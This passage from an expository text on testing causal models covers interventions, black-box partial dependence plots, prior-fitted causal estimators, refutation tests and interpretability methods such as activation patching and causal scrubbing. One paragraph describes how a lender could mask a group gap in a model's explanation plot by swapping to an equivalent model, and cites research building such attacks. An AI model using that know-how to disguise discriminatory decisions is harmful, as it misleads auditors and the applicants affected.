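None of these conditions refers to how much X affects Y, so a researcher can look for violations before seeing the result. A prediction about the effect can then fail, which is an improvement on Sofia's rule. But the conditions are themselves causal claims. A researcher may need further experiments to establish that an exercise programme affects mortality only through weight, and will then have to check that those experiments used proper interventions too. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that this could lead to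 an infinite regress, a problem the philosopher Michael Baumgartner raised in 2009.

In 1906 the physicist Pierre Duhem argued more generally that an experiment in physics never tests a single hypothesis, only a group of them. The philosopher W. V. Quine extended this claim to all knowledge in 1951, and philosophers now call it the Duhem–Quine thesis. In a causal experiment, the group includes the model and the assumptions that the measurements were accurate and that the experimenter performed the intended intervention. A failed prediction shows that at least one hypothesis in the group is false, but not which one.

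When a prediction fails, something other than the main theory may be wrong. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory of gravity and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They tried the same explanation for an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but the planet they proposed did not exist, and explaining the anomaly required a new theory of gravity. In both cases, astronomers could check the explanation by looking for the planet.

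Sofia's claim that Omar also set A would be just as reasonable if she had separate evidence for it, such as a record that he turned a dial controlling A. The circular rule goes further than the Duhem–Quine thesis because it makes separate evidence irrelevant. Under that rule, a failed prediction is enough to show that the experimenter did not perform the intended intervention.

### Can a protocol settle the question in advance?

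Real experiments rarely go like Omar's. Researchers usually state in a protocol what they will do and which variable this sets, so they can't disqualify the action after seeing the results. Jørgensen and colleagues accept that much of science succeeds this way, with protocols, background knowledge and conventions implicitly restricting which actions count.

This answer works well when the variable is an action. If X records whether a clinic offered someone a drug, then offering it by lottery sets X, with little left to dispute. The answer is weaker when X is a state such as body mass index. Researchers could declare in a protocol that a year of supervised exercise counts as lowering body mass index by three points. If mortality then did not fall as the model predicted, the model might be wrong, or the exercise might have affected mortality other than by lowering body mass index. The protocol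 prevents researchers from changing the rule afterwards, but it doesn't ensure that the rule is a good one.

No protocol can specify every detail. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of cataract surgery, which different doctors perform at different times of day with slightly different equipment. Treating all these operations as one intervention assumes that the differences do not affect the outcome. Researchers can at least test this causal assumption by comparing the results of different doctors.

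A similar comparison can help with body weight. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* quotes a suggestion by Yanovski and colleagues that a trial could randomly assign people to several treatments that cause weight loss through different mechanisms. If the treatments improved health by similar amounts, the weight loss itself would probably be responsible. This would be stronger evidence than a single treatment could provide, although the treatments might still share a side effect. Different results would also be informative. The three ways of raising total cholesterol by one unit changed the heart disease score by 2, −1 and 0.5, which is a good reason to stop treating total cholesterol as a single cause.

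Protocols help least in fields that don't yet have shared conventions. Jørgensen and colleagues mention attempts to make a language model more honest. Developers might train it on people's ratings of its answers, or use constitutional AI, which relies on feedback guided by written principles. Either method could also change other traits, and no convention settles whether both count as the same intervention on honesty. The problem is worse when a language model proposes an experiment and a human scientist carries it out, because they may differ on what it means to change only one thing.

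Inside a neural network, by contrast, intervening on an activation means setting it to a chosen value. Jørgensen and colleagues consider the circular rule harmless here, because the network's design shows which causal model is correct without an experiment. The ambiguity returns when researchers want to intervene on a concept such as honesty, because they have to choose which activations represent it.

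## Testing opaque causal models from the outside

Choosing a model's inputs and recording its outputs is an experiment with a clear intervention, because it is fairly clear what entering a number into a program means. But the experiment is on the program, so learning about the world from it requires further assumptions.

### What a black-box predictor shows about causes

Suppose a black box f predicts an outcome Y from an input X and other inputs C. Analysts often use a partial dependence plot to see how its predictions depend on X. For each value x, they set X to x for everyone in a data set, keep each person's C, and average the predictions. *Causality Learning* (2020) gives the formula, which for discrete inputs is

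PD(x) = Σ_c f(x, c) P(c).

In 2021 the statisticians Qingyuan Zhao and Trevor Hastie pointed out that this can equal a causal effect. If the black box is accurate, f(x, c) is the average of Y among people with X = x and C = c, and the formula is the same one that justified averaging employment rates in the job-training example. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) reports their finding that the plot estimates the effect of X on Y if C satisfies the back-door criterion. This means that C contains nothing that X affects, and controlling for C blocks every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X.

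We cannot tell from the black box whether the criterion holds. For a perfect predictor of cholesterol from diet alone, the plot rises by 40 percentage points. That is the diet's true effect under the original diet model, but the plot would look the same under the chain Y → X → Z, where the true effect is zero.

An input's effect on the model's prediction is much easier to establish than its effect on the real outcome. A tester can enter one person's details twice, changing only the diet, and see both predictions, but no one can observe both of that person's potential outcomes in the world.

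Even a correct account of the predictor can mislead someone interested in total effects. *DoWhy* (Sharma, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2021) describes a data set in which a coin flip decides the treatment t, a mediator m copies t with an error rate of 5%, and the outcome is y = 10m + noise. An accurate predictor given both t and m predicts 10m whatever the value of t, so the partial dependence plot for t is flat. Yet the treatment raises average m from 0.05 to 0.95, and therefore average y by 9.

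*Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots show natural direct effects on the prediction, with the other inputs kept at the values they had before the intervention. It also proposes a total dependence plot, in which the other inputs respond to the change. In the example, this plot would rise by 9. Drawing a total dependence plot requires a causal model of how the inputs affect one another, which the black box does not contain.

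A partial dependence plot can also depend on people who don't exist. Suppose all of a lender's applicants from group A live in the north and all those from group B live in the south. One model approves applicants if they belong to A, and another approves them if they live in the north. Both approve everyone in A and reject everyone in B. But the plot for group membership shows a gap of 100 percentage points for the first model and no gap for the second, because the plot also averages over predictions for northern members of B and southern members of A, who don't exist. The lender could hide the gap by switching to the second model, without changing any real decision. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* constructs attacks like this, which change a model's predictions mainly for unrealistic combinations of inputs.

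### Neural networks inside a causal model

Kevin Xia, Kai-Zhan Lee, Yoshua Bengio and Elias Bareinboim introduced neural causal models in *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021). These are structural causal models in which a neural network computes each variable from its direct causes and random noise.

For any structural causal model whose variables take finitely many values, there is provably a neural causal model that gives the same answers to all questions about observations, interventions and counterfactuals. This flexibility does not help identify the right model, because neural causal models can represent rival models equally well. The causal hierarchy theorem therefore applies to them too.

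Xia and colleagues restore the missing information by imposing a causal graph. Each network receives only the inputs the graph allows, and two networks share noise only where the graph has a double-headed arrow. To find out whether the graph and the records identify an effect, they train two models to fit the records, one with the effect as large as possible and the other with it as small as possible. If both models give the same value for the effect, it is identified.

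In the diet example, both models would put P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) at 0.7 if the graph had no double-headed arrows. Suppose instead that a double-headed arrow allowed diet and cholesterol to have a hidden common cause. The records show that 14% of the population dieted and had Y = 1, but not how many of the 80% who did not diet would have had Y = 1 on the diet. The probability could be anywhere from 0.14, if none of them would, to 0.94, if all of them would. The two models would settle at these two extremes, and more records would not bring them closer together.

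If the networks are large enough and the training has worked, a failure to fit the records can be evidence against the graph. Like an independence test, this could rule out Z → X ← Y for the diet records but could not distinguish the fork from the chain. The comparison of the two models also depends on the training, since a model that stops short of the true maximum or minimum can make an unidentified effect look identified.

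### Estimators trained on simulated worlds

Since 2025, researchers have trained networks that estimate causal effects from new data sets without any retraining. Do-PFN, by Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, learned to do this by repeating four steps over millions of simulated causal models:

1. Draw a random graph, with random functions and noise.
2. Generate a table of observational records from it.
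3. Intervene on the treatment in the simulation and generate the resulting outcomes.
4. Show the network the records, ask it to predict the outcomes of the intervention, and adjust its parameters to reduce the error.

The network is small by current standards, with 7.3 million parameters, and training took 48 hours on one graphics card. A user gives it a table of real records and a person's characteristics, and it returns a probability distribution for that person's outcome under each treatment.

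Other teams made different choices about what to simulate. *CausalPFN* (Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues, 2025) uses only processes that satisfy unconfoundedness. *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) introduces CausalFM, which has a separate network for each set of assumptions and relies on users to choose among them from their knowledge of the subject. *Black Box Causal Inference* (2025) trains on models with at most three variables. *Use What You Know* (2026) lets users supply whatever part of the graph they know.

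| Estimator | Causal models simulated in training | What the user has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Do-PFN | Many graphs, some with hidden common causes | The mix of simulated models suits the real problem |
| CausalPFN | Only models without hidden confounding | Unconfoundedness |
| CausalFM | One set each for unconfoundedness, the front-door method and instruments | The assumptions of the chosen network |
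| *Use What You Know* | Many graphs | The mix suits the problem, and the supplied part of the graph is right |

### Where the assumptions are hidden

The simulated models act as a Bayesian prior, a set of beliefs held before seeing the data. An ideally trained network would give

P(y | do(t), records) = Σ_m P(y | do(t), m) P(m | records),

where the sum is over the simulated causal models m. Records shift the weights towards models that fit them better. When two models fit equally well, the ratio of their weights stays what it was in training.

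Suppose the original diet model and its rival produce the same records. In the original, putting everyone on the diet gives 70% of people Y = 1, while in the rival the diet does nothing and the share stays at 38%. If the original appeared three times as often in a network's training, the network would estimate 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 38% = 62%, whether it received a thousand records or a billion. A network trained only on models without hidden confounding would not have been trained on the rival, so it would estimate 70% and become more confident as the records accumulated.

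Published guarantees for these estimators are consistent with this. Robertson and colleagues prove that their training brings the network as close as possible, on average over the simulated models, to the true distribution of outcomes under an intervention, but they state that this does not mean the network can estimate every causal effect. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) reports that CausalPFN's developers prove its estimates converge to the truth if and only if the simulated models make the quantity identifiable.

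When a network is trained on a broader mix of causal models, its output can at least reflect uncertainty. Robertson and colleagues tested Do-PFN on six types of causal graph, with 100 simulated data sets for each. For the type in which a hidden confounder made the effect impossible to identify, Do-PFN gave wide distributions, and their intervals contained the true outcomes about as often as they should have. This is encouraging, but the test data came from simulations much like those used in training. Intervals that are right on average over one mix of causal models can be wrong over another, and nobody knows which mix real problems come from.

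*Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026) trains a model on a prior that covers every structural causal model with discrete variables, to give bounds instead of a single answer. For the diet with a possible hidden confounder, the right bounds would be 14% and 94%. *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (2026) instead trains a network to indicate when its estimates are trustworthy. This signal can only be a rough guide, because the diet records look the same whether or not a hidden factor produced them.

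### How the estimators perform

Most evaluations use partly simulated data, because the true effects are then known. The RealCause benchmark fits a generative model to real records and uses it to draw artificial outcomes. Stith and colleagues used versions based on LaLonde's job-training data, with comparison groups from two national surveys. The table gives the error in the average effect as a share of the true effect:

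| Method | Current Population Survey | Panel Study of Income Dynamics | Median running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 17% | 24% | 18 seconds |
| Do-PFN | 88% | 89% | 115 seconds |
| CausalFM | 94% | 95% | 31 seconds |
| Separate predictors for treated and untreated people | 28% | 4% | 30 minutes |
| Weighting by propensity score | 15% | 8% | Not reported |

Do-PFN and CausalFM estimated only a small fraction of the true effect. Their errors barely varied between data sets, which suggests that these networks systematically shrink effects towards zero. CausalPFN did about as well as the conventional methods and ran much faster, partly because the researchers gave each conventional predictor 15 minutes of tuning, and the method in the fourth row needs two predictors. One of the survey's authors, Jesse Cresswell, also helped to develop CausalPFN, but a separate team ranked the three networks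 in the same order on RealCause's LaLonde data.

*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that keeps a simulated world fixed and changes which variables an estimator is given. One version provides the confounder, and the other three provide a mediator, an instrument or two proxies for the confounder. Each version contains enough information to identify the same effect. Across 40 such worlds, CausalFM had the lowest error with the instrument. In the other three versions, the best method combined a general-purpose predictor called TabPFN with an explicit identification formula. This may be partly because CausalPFN and Do-PFN have no input for marking a variable as an instrument or a proxy.

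Jung and colleagues then changed the simulated worlds. Reversing the direction of the confounding did not change the true effect, but CausalPFN's estimates changed considerably. Doubling the true effect should have doubled the estimates, but Do-PFN's estimates largely did not change with it. An average error would not have revealed these two different faults.

Another test used negative controls from real trials to check whether the estimators report effects where none exist. The controls were outcomes that researchers had measured before the treatment began, so the true effect was zero. CausalFM came closest to zero of the three pre-trained networks in all three trials. In an Illinois trial that offered unemployed people a bonus for finding work, its mean squared error was 0.002, compared with 0.005 for CausalPFN and 0.125 for Do-PFN. But a program that always answered "no effect" would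 get a perfect score, so this test is informative only alongside one in which the treatment has an effect. In the LaLonde data, where it does, CausalFM missed about 95% of the effect.

Researchers have documented other failures. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) finds that the choice of simulated models can bias estimates. Stith and colleagues report a suggestion that this happens because the simulations contained too little confounding. They also cite a study in which CausalPFN's intervals contained the true value too rarely, though it is unclear whether the researchers had calibrated the network first. Another study they cite covers the errors that arise when users include variables measured after the treatment.

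### What a simulated benchmark can show

RealCause keeps the real characteristics and the real imbalance between the groups, but it generates outcomes from the recorded characteristics alone, so no hidden confounder can exist. A good score therefore shows that a method adjusts well for recorded characteristics when there is no hidden confounding. That condition is the assumption most in doubt for LaLonde's real data, where every method failed Imbens and Xu's negative control.

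The benchmark also assumes how a person's outcomes with and without treatment are correlated, which no experiment can test. Danisman, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* that RealCause draws the two outcomes independently. They consider this implausible, since whatever makes someone do well with a treatment often helps them without it. In the graphs used to test Do-PFN, the correlation is close to 1 wherever it can be calculated.

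Danisman and colleagues train networks on each simulated person's outcomes under two conditions, so that the networks learn how the outcomes are related. They tested the networks on records of twins, treating the heavier and lighter twin as the same person under two conditions. The networks predicted one twin's outcome from the other's with 22% to 48% less squared error than networks that relied on a guessed correlation. The gain depends on real twins resembling simulated people. For an ordinary treatment, the relation between the two outcomes still comes from the simulations. Danisman and colleagues conclude that such networks "do not solve causal inference" at present.

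Results on one benchmark may also be a poor guide to results on another. Jung and colleagues compared ten methods on three partly simulated data sets. One of them, the X-learner using TabPFN for its predictions, had the lowest error on one data set and the highest on the other two.

A simulation that closely resembled the real process would be a better guide, but Grünbaum, Stern and Lang (2023) argue in *Quantitative probing* that anyone who knew the process well enough to simulate it would not need the causal analysis. Simulations are most useful for finding faults, because an estimator that fails when all its assumptions hold is unlikely to do better when they don't.

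### Refutation tests

DoWhy, a widely used open-source program, takes a causal graph from the user, estimates the effect, and then offers a set of refutation tests that need no simulated world. Each test changes the data in a way that should have a known result. The table applies three of them to the rival diet model, in which the diet does nothing but the records suggest that it raises the share with Y = 1 by 40 percentage points:

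| Test | Change to the data | Result needed to pass | Result for the false diet estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo treatment | Replace the diet with coin flips | Effect near zero | Near zero |
| Random common cause | Add an unrelated random variable and adjust for it | Little change | Still about 40 points |
| Data subset | Use a random part of the records | Little change | Still about 40 points |

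The estimate passes all three tests, although it is entirely due to confounding. The placebo test replaces the treatment with coin flips, which are unrelated to both the hidden factor and the outcome, so it removes the bias that the analyst needs to detect. Adding a random variable leaves the bias in place because that variable is also unrelated to the hidden factor, and a subset of the records is as confounded as the full set.

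These tests catch other mistakes. A program that searches hundreds of subgroups and reports the largest difference will find one even when the treatment is replaced with a coin flip, so the placebo test will expose the problem. Adding a random variable can reveal an estimator that reacts to noise, and taking subsets can reveal an estimate that depends on a few unusual people. The tests may not identify the cause of a problem, though. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, an analyst adjusts for an instrument as if it were a confounder. Repeating the analysis on resampled data shows that the estimate is unstable, but not whether the adjustment or a shortage of data is responsible.

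The mediator example is worse because the tests don't detect the error. An analyst who mistakes m for a confounder and adjusts for it will estimate an effect of zero, with a narrow confidence interval, when the true effect is 9. The estimate stays at zero when the analyst substitutes a placebo treatment, adds a random variable or uses any large subset of the data. Sharma and colleagues conclude that only outside knowledge or a randomised experiment could reveal the mistake. They recommend running the analysis under both graphs to see how much the estimate depends on which graph is used.

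Grünbaum and colleagues think generic tests like these "might be too weak a filter", and suggest checking the model against known effects. An analyst lists other effects whose size experts are sure of, uses the same model to estimate them, and trusts the main estimate less if the model gets them wrong. This can catch errors that DoWhy's tests miss, but only if the known effects depend on the doubtful assumption. Suppose a trial had shown that the diet raises the share of people with Z = 1 by 20 percentage points. Both the original diet model and the rival would predict this correctly, so the check would not help choose between them.

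A model with an explicit mechanism gives researchers more to check than an opaque one. In *When thinking about causal inference, mechanistic or process models are important*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2025) gives the example of a pharmacological model that follows a drug's concentration through different parts of the body. The model predicts the concentration in each part over time, whereas a black-box estimate gives only the change in the outcome. Gelman prefers mechanisms mainly because researchers nearly always want to apply a result to new people or conditions, and an average effect alone gives little guidance on how to do that.

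### Inferring a causal model from an agent's choices

If a system that makes decisions rather than estimates acts well when conditions change, its choices may show what it has learned about cause and effect, even to someone who cannot look inside it. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a theorem of this kind in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024).

The diet example illustrates the idea behind the proof. Suppose an agent bets on whether a person has Y = 1 and wins a dollar if it is right. An experimenter announces that they will put the person on the diet with probability q and otherwise use a drug that sets Y to 0. If p is the chance of Y = 1 on the diet, a bet on Y = 1 wins with probability q × p. A perfect agent therefore switches from betting on Y = 0 to betting on Y = 1 when q × p passes one half. If the experimenter raises q gradually and the agent switches at q = 0.714,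 then p = 0.5/0.714 ≈ 0.7. An agent that acted on the rival model, with p = 0.38, would never switch.

By combining many such choices, Richens and Everitt recover the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects the agent's reward. The theorem has demanding conditions:

- The observer knows which variables matter and how the reward depends on them.
- The agent's decision does not affect the other variables that determine the reward.
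- No single way of deciding is best under all conditions.
- The agent chooses optimally under a large family of interventions and random mixtures of them, and receives a description of each one.

Even then, the result covers only almost all environments, because exact coincidences in the probabilities can hide a relation. A second theorem covers agents that are nearly optimal. The observer of such an agent recovers the probabilities approximately and may miss weak arrows. When the agent's shortfall from optimal is small, the error in the probabilities grows in proportion to it.

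Applying the theorem still requires experiments, because an observer has to know that the agent performs well under the interventions, and checking this means carrying them out or trusting someone who has. The theorem also shows that training on observational records alone cannot, in general, produce an agent this robust, since such an agent's choices would reveal causal facts that the records do not contain.

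In 2025 Richens and Everitt, with David Abel and Alexis Bellot, proved a related result for agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. The result assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see which state it is in, and that it is possible to get from any state to any other. Suppose that an action opens a door 70% of the time. An observer asks the agent to try the action ten times, after a first move that commits it to one of two goals: at most k successes, or more than k. With k = 6, the second goal has a 65% chance of success, so a good agent chooses it. With k = 7, the first goal has a 62% chance, so the agent switches to that one. From the switch at 7 out of 10, the observer can infer a probability of about 0.7, and goals with more attempts make the estimate more precise.

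This method recovers the probability of each outcome of each action in each state, but not which features of a state affect which others, so it yields less than the 2024 theorem. The proof also assumes that the agent can pursue goals that take many steps, because an agent concerned only with the next step can act perfectly without its choices revealing these probabilities. Neither theorem shows how the agent stores its knowledge, and finding that out requires access to its internal activations.

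### Good predictions from an incoherent model

A system can predict well under familiar conditions without having a coherent model. Keyon Vafa and colleagues demonstrated this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) by training networks of the kind used in language models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York City. Given a start, a destination and the turns so far, the networks almost always proposed a legal next turn, even though they had not learned a coherent map of the streets.

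Two further tests suggested otherwise. The first checked whether a network allowed the same continuations after two routes that led to the same junction and had the same destination. The second checked whether it allowed some continuations after only one of two routes that led to different junctions. Networks trained on efficient routes often failed both tests. The researchers also reconstructed the map that best fitted a network's directions, and it contained streets that do not exist, some of which passed over others.

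The failure left the networks poor at handling detours. When the researchers replaced about 1% of a network's turns with other legal turns, the share of journeys it completed correctly fell from nearly all to about two thirds. Training on random journeys instead of efficient ones gave much more coherent results, probably because random journeys include wrong turns and recoveries that efficient ones leave out. The networks trained on efficient routes do not contradict Richens and Everitt's theorem, because they lacked the robustness it assumes.

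In a 2025 paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and other colleagues trained a network on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it further on a small amount of data about the forces acting on the planets, to see whether it would base its force predictions on Newton's law of gravitation. The formula that best described those predictions barely resembled Newton's law and differed between samples of solar systems.

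## Testing explanations of neural networks by intervening inside them

Someone who has a neural network's parameters can run experiments on it that no doctor could run on a patient. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network as a structural causal model:

H₁ = f₁(X),  H₂ = f₂(H₁),  Y = f₃(H₂).

X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are layers of activations, and Y is the output. The only noise is the choice of input, which determines all the activations and the output. A researcher can run the network, record every activation, then run it again on the same input with one activation set to a different value. The two runs give both potential outcomes for the same unit.

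This access removes many of the assumptions that researchers need in medicine and economics:

| Problem with people | Inside a network |
|---|---|
| Hidden factors may influence both treatment and outcome | The researcher sets the activation directly, and no variable is hidden |
| Some people had no chance of getting the treatment | The researcher can set any activation on any input |
| Each person has only one observed outcome | The researcher can rerun the same input |
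| Nobody can smoke and have the blood pressure they would have had as a non-smoker | The researcher can copy an intermediate value from one run into another |
| Effects along two paths may cancel | The researcher can hold one path fixed and measure the other |
| People drop out, affect one another or give inaccurate answers | Each run is complete, separate and exactly recorded |

Geiger and colleagues conclude that researchers can hold claims about networks to a higher standard of falsification than claims about brains or economies. But they still need several assumptions:

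- The chosen activations really stand for the concept in the explanation.
- The tested inputs and interventions represent the ones that the explanation is supposed to cover.
- The score captures the behaviour of interest.
- The network works in the same way during the intervention as it does when nobody interferes.

### Probes give observational evidence

To train a probe, researchers run a network on many inputs, record its activations, and fit a small model that predicts some property of the input from those activations. If the probe is accurate on new inputs, the activations contain information about the property, but this doesn't show that the network uses it. In the diet example, body mass helped to predict cholesterol even though neither affected the other, and a probe's accuracy likewise shows only an association. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a layer can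 carry information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

The probe may also be using information other than the property it is meant to detect. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category. The activations may identify only the word, and the probe can then learn which words are usually nouns.

Experiments have found that probes can read information from activations that don't affect a network's output, and can fail to read it from activations that do. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations didn't change the network's answer. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at those positions did change the answer, although probes recovered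 little about the count from them. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that a part of the network is unimportant.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared features used by both a probe and the model with features used only by the probe. Removing the shared features changed the model's output much more often than removing the same number of probe-only or random features.

### Activation patching

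Activation patching tests whether part of a network affects a behaviour. Researchers often try it on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019 with about 124 million parameters, using prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model should continue with "Mary". The behaviour score g is the strength of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". The procedure is:

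1. Run the model on the clean prompt and record its activations and the score, g_clean.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, with the names changed so that the preference for "Mary" disappears, and record g_corr.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the activations of the chosen part with those from the clean run. Record g_patch.

The recovery is

(g_patch − g_corr) / (g_clean − g_corr).

If the clean score is 4, the corrupted score is 0 and the patched score is 3, the patch recovers 75% of the behaviour. Asiaee sets recovery values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. This makes the average easier to analyse statistically, but it hides parts of the network that suppress the behaviour.

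Patching is a form of mediation analysis, but it needs no cross-world assumption, because the researcher can carry out the imagined combination.

High recovery alone is weak evidence of how the network works. In the three-equation network above, copying the whole of H₂ from the clean run always recovers 100%, because the output depends only on H₂. High recovery is informative when the patched part is small. Even then, it shows that the part carries enough information to restore the behaviour, but does not identify that information.

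The direction of the patch also matters. Suppose two parts can each produce the right answer alone. Copying either one from the clean run into the corrupted run restores the behaviour, but corrupting either one in the clean run leaves it unchanged, because the other still produces the answer. A researcher who tried only the second experiment would conclude that neither part matters.

### Interchange interventions

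To test a claim about what a part of a network represents, researchers need an explanation that predicts a specific output for each patch. Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. According to the explanation, it first computes S = a + b and then adds c, and a certain group of units holds S.

The base input is (1, 2, 3), for which the network outputs 6. The source input is (4, 1, 5), for which S is 5. An interchange intervention runs the network on the base input, but with the units for S taken from the source run. If the explanation is right, the output must be 5 + 3 = 8. The result would usually be different if the units held something else:

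| What the units really hold | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | 8 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 |
| a | 9 |
| b | 5 |
| b + c | 7 |
| a + b + c | 10 |
| c | 8 |

The last row shows why one swap isn't enough. In both inputs c equals a + b, so swapping units that held only c would also give 8. With (4, 1, 6) as the source, swapping units that held a + b would still give 8, but swapping units that held c would give 9.

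Causal abstraction generalises this test. An alignment map assigns a group of activations to each variable of a simple causal model and specifies which activation values correspond to each value of that variable. We can then intervene on the network, run it, and translate the result into the simple model's terms, or we can translate the intervention first and apply it to the simple model. The simple model is a causal abstraction of the network if both methods always give the same result.

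Interchange accuracy is the share of interchange interventions for which the network and the simple model give the same output. If the base and source are always the same input, it reduces to ordinary accuracy, which compares only the two models' outputs.

Geiger and colleagues use a task with two pairs of shapes, where the right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The simple model compares the shapes within each pair and then compares the two results. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, so there are 6,561 ways to choose a base and a source, and 531,441 ways to choose a base and two sources. They built a network by hand, and a program confirmed that every intervention on it gave the predicted result. Because the network is deterministic and the test covered every case, it verified an exact equality, which finite samples can't do.

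Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. In the shapes task, suppose all inputs are equally likely and a researcher wrongly picks units that do nothing. A random source pair and the base pair either both match or both don't 5/9 of the time. In those cases, the simple model correctly predicts no change, so the wrong alignment still scores 56%.

### Searching for an alignment

A network may spread a variable over many units. In the addition example, suppose two units hold

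h₁ = S + 2c,  h₂ = S − 2c,

and later layers compute the output as (3h₁ + h₂)/4, which equals S + c. On the base input (1, 2, 3) the units are (9, −3), and on the source input (4, 1, 6) they are (17, −7). The explanation predicts an output of 8 after a swap of S. Swapping h₁ alone gives 12, and swapping h₂ alone gives 5, so neither unit holds S. But the sum h₁ + h₂ is always 2S. Taking the sum from the source and keeping the difference from the base gives units of (11, −1), and the output is 8.

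Distributed alignment search looks for such combinations automatically:

1. Choose a simple causal model, a layer, and the number of dimensions allowed for each variable.
2. Start with some rotation of the layer's activations, which gives new coordinates that are mixtures of the original units.
3. Swap the coordinates assigned to a variable between pairs of inputs, rotate back, and let the network finish its computation.
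4. Adjust the rotation to make the outputs closer to the simple model's predictions, without changing the network itself, and repeat.
5. Measure interchange accuracy on new pairs of inputs.

Geiger and other colleagues introduced the method in 2023, using a network trained on the shapes task. The network's weights did not show how it worked, but the search found a rotation under which the simple model was a causal abstraction of the network. Wu and colleagues extended the method that year and applied it to a language model with 7 billion parameters.

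Researchers have since found that a search optimised to make an explanation pass can succeed for the wrong reason. If the search uses a sufficiently flexible nonlinear map instead of a rotation, it can align any network with any algorithm. A rotation can also produce a false success. Suppose unit u stores a copy of S that no later layer reads. Unit v is 0 on every normal input, but later layers would add 2v to the output if v were nonzero. The network's real calculation happens elsewhere. The units (u, v) are (3, 0) on the base input and (5, 0) on the source input. Replacing the base input's sum u + v with the source input's, while keeping the base input's difference u − v, sets the units to (4, 1). Later layers then add 2 to the output, raising it from 6 to 8, exactly as the explanation predicts.

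The same thing happens for every pair of inputs, so interchange accuracy is 100% for two units that do not contribute to the normal calculation. Makelov and colleagues described an illusion of this type in 2023, and Wu and colleagues disputed how often it occurs in practice.

### Causal scrubbing

Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed causal scrubbing in 2022. An interchange test checks whether the output changes as an explanation predicts, while a scrubbing test checks whether it stays the same when the researcher randomises everything that shouldn't matter. The researcher provides a simple causal model and specifies which component of the network stands for which variable, and the procedure then works backwards from the output:

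1. For each connection that the explanation treats as irrelevant, replace the incoming activation with one from a randomly chosen input.
2. For each connection that it treats as relevant, choose a random input on which the receiving component's variable has the same value as on the original input, and take the activation from there.
3. Repeat this for the components that supplied those activations, back to the input layer.
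4. Measure how much of the network's original performance remains.

In the addition example, a researcher who starts with (1, 2, 3) could replace the activations that feed the units for S with those from (0, 3, 9), because a + b is 3 in both. If the explanation is right, the output stays at 6. If the units held b + c instead, their value would change from 5 to 12 and the output would be wrong.

Geiger and colleagues note that scrubbing uses the simple model only to choose replacement inputs and never intervenes on it. A good score therefore doesn't show that the variables behave as predicted when someone changes them. Scrubbing also doesn't penalise unnecessary detail. If every component in an explanation depends on every detail of the input, the only allowed replacement is the original input, so scrubbing changes nothing and the explanation gets a perfect score. A high score is more impressive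 when the explanation allows the researcher to randomise a lot.

### Testing circuits

Many explanations identify a circuit without specifying what each part computes. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, test three properties that an ideal circuit would have:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit alone performs as well as the full network. The test counts how often each does better, and allows the circuit to win on between 40% and 60% of inputs.
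- **Independence.** After the removal of the circuit, the performance of what remains is unrelated to the performance of the original network.
- **Minimality.** The circuit has no unnecessary connections. The test adds random paths to the circuit and measures the effect of removing one of the added connections. Every real connection should matter more than most of these.

They applied the tests to six circuits. Two belonged to networks that a compiler had built from short programs, so the correct circuit was known. Researchers had found the other four in trained language models. Of these four, one repeats sequences that appeared earlier in a text (induction), one handles sentences like the one about Mary and John, one completes a date range with a later year, and one predicts variable names in code documentation.

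| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Mary and John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Code documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass in the main results, fail in the appendix |

The circuits from trained models fell well short on the equivalence test, doing better than the full network on between 3% and 24% of inputs. But the test ignores the size of the difference, so a circuit that was always slightly worse would also fail. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections from the later-year circuit, and about a fifth from the Mary-and-John circuit, with little effect on how closely either circuit imitated the model.

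Passing the equivalence or independence test is also weak evidence, because Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss violations. The induction circuit passed the independence test on a data set of 40 text sequences.

The circuits were still much better than random ones. The Mary-and-John and later-year circuits imitated the full model significantly better than random circuits of up to 90% of the model's size. Removing any of the four trained circuits did more damage than removing an equally large random set of connections from the rest of the network.

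But the measured damage depended partly on how the researchers removed connections. When they replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts, removing the whole circuit for the Mary-and-John or later-year task did more damage than removing the entire model. This did not happen when they set activations to zero.

### How many interventions are enough?

Nobody can try every pair of prompts on a language model, so researchers test a sample. Asiaee treats the result as an estimate of an average over a stated population:

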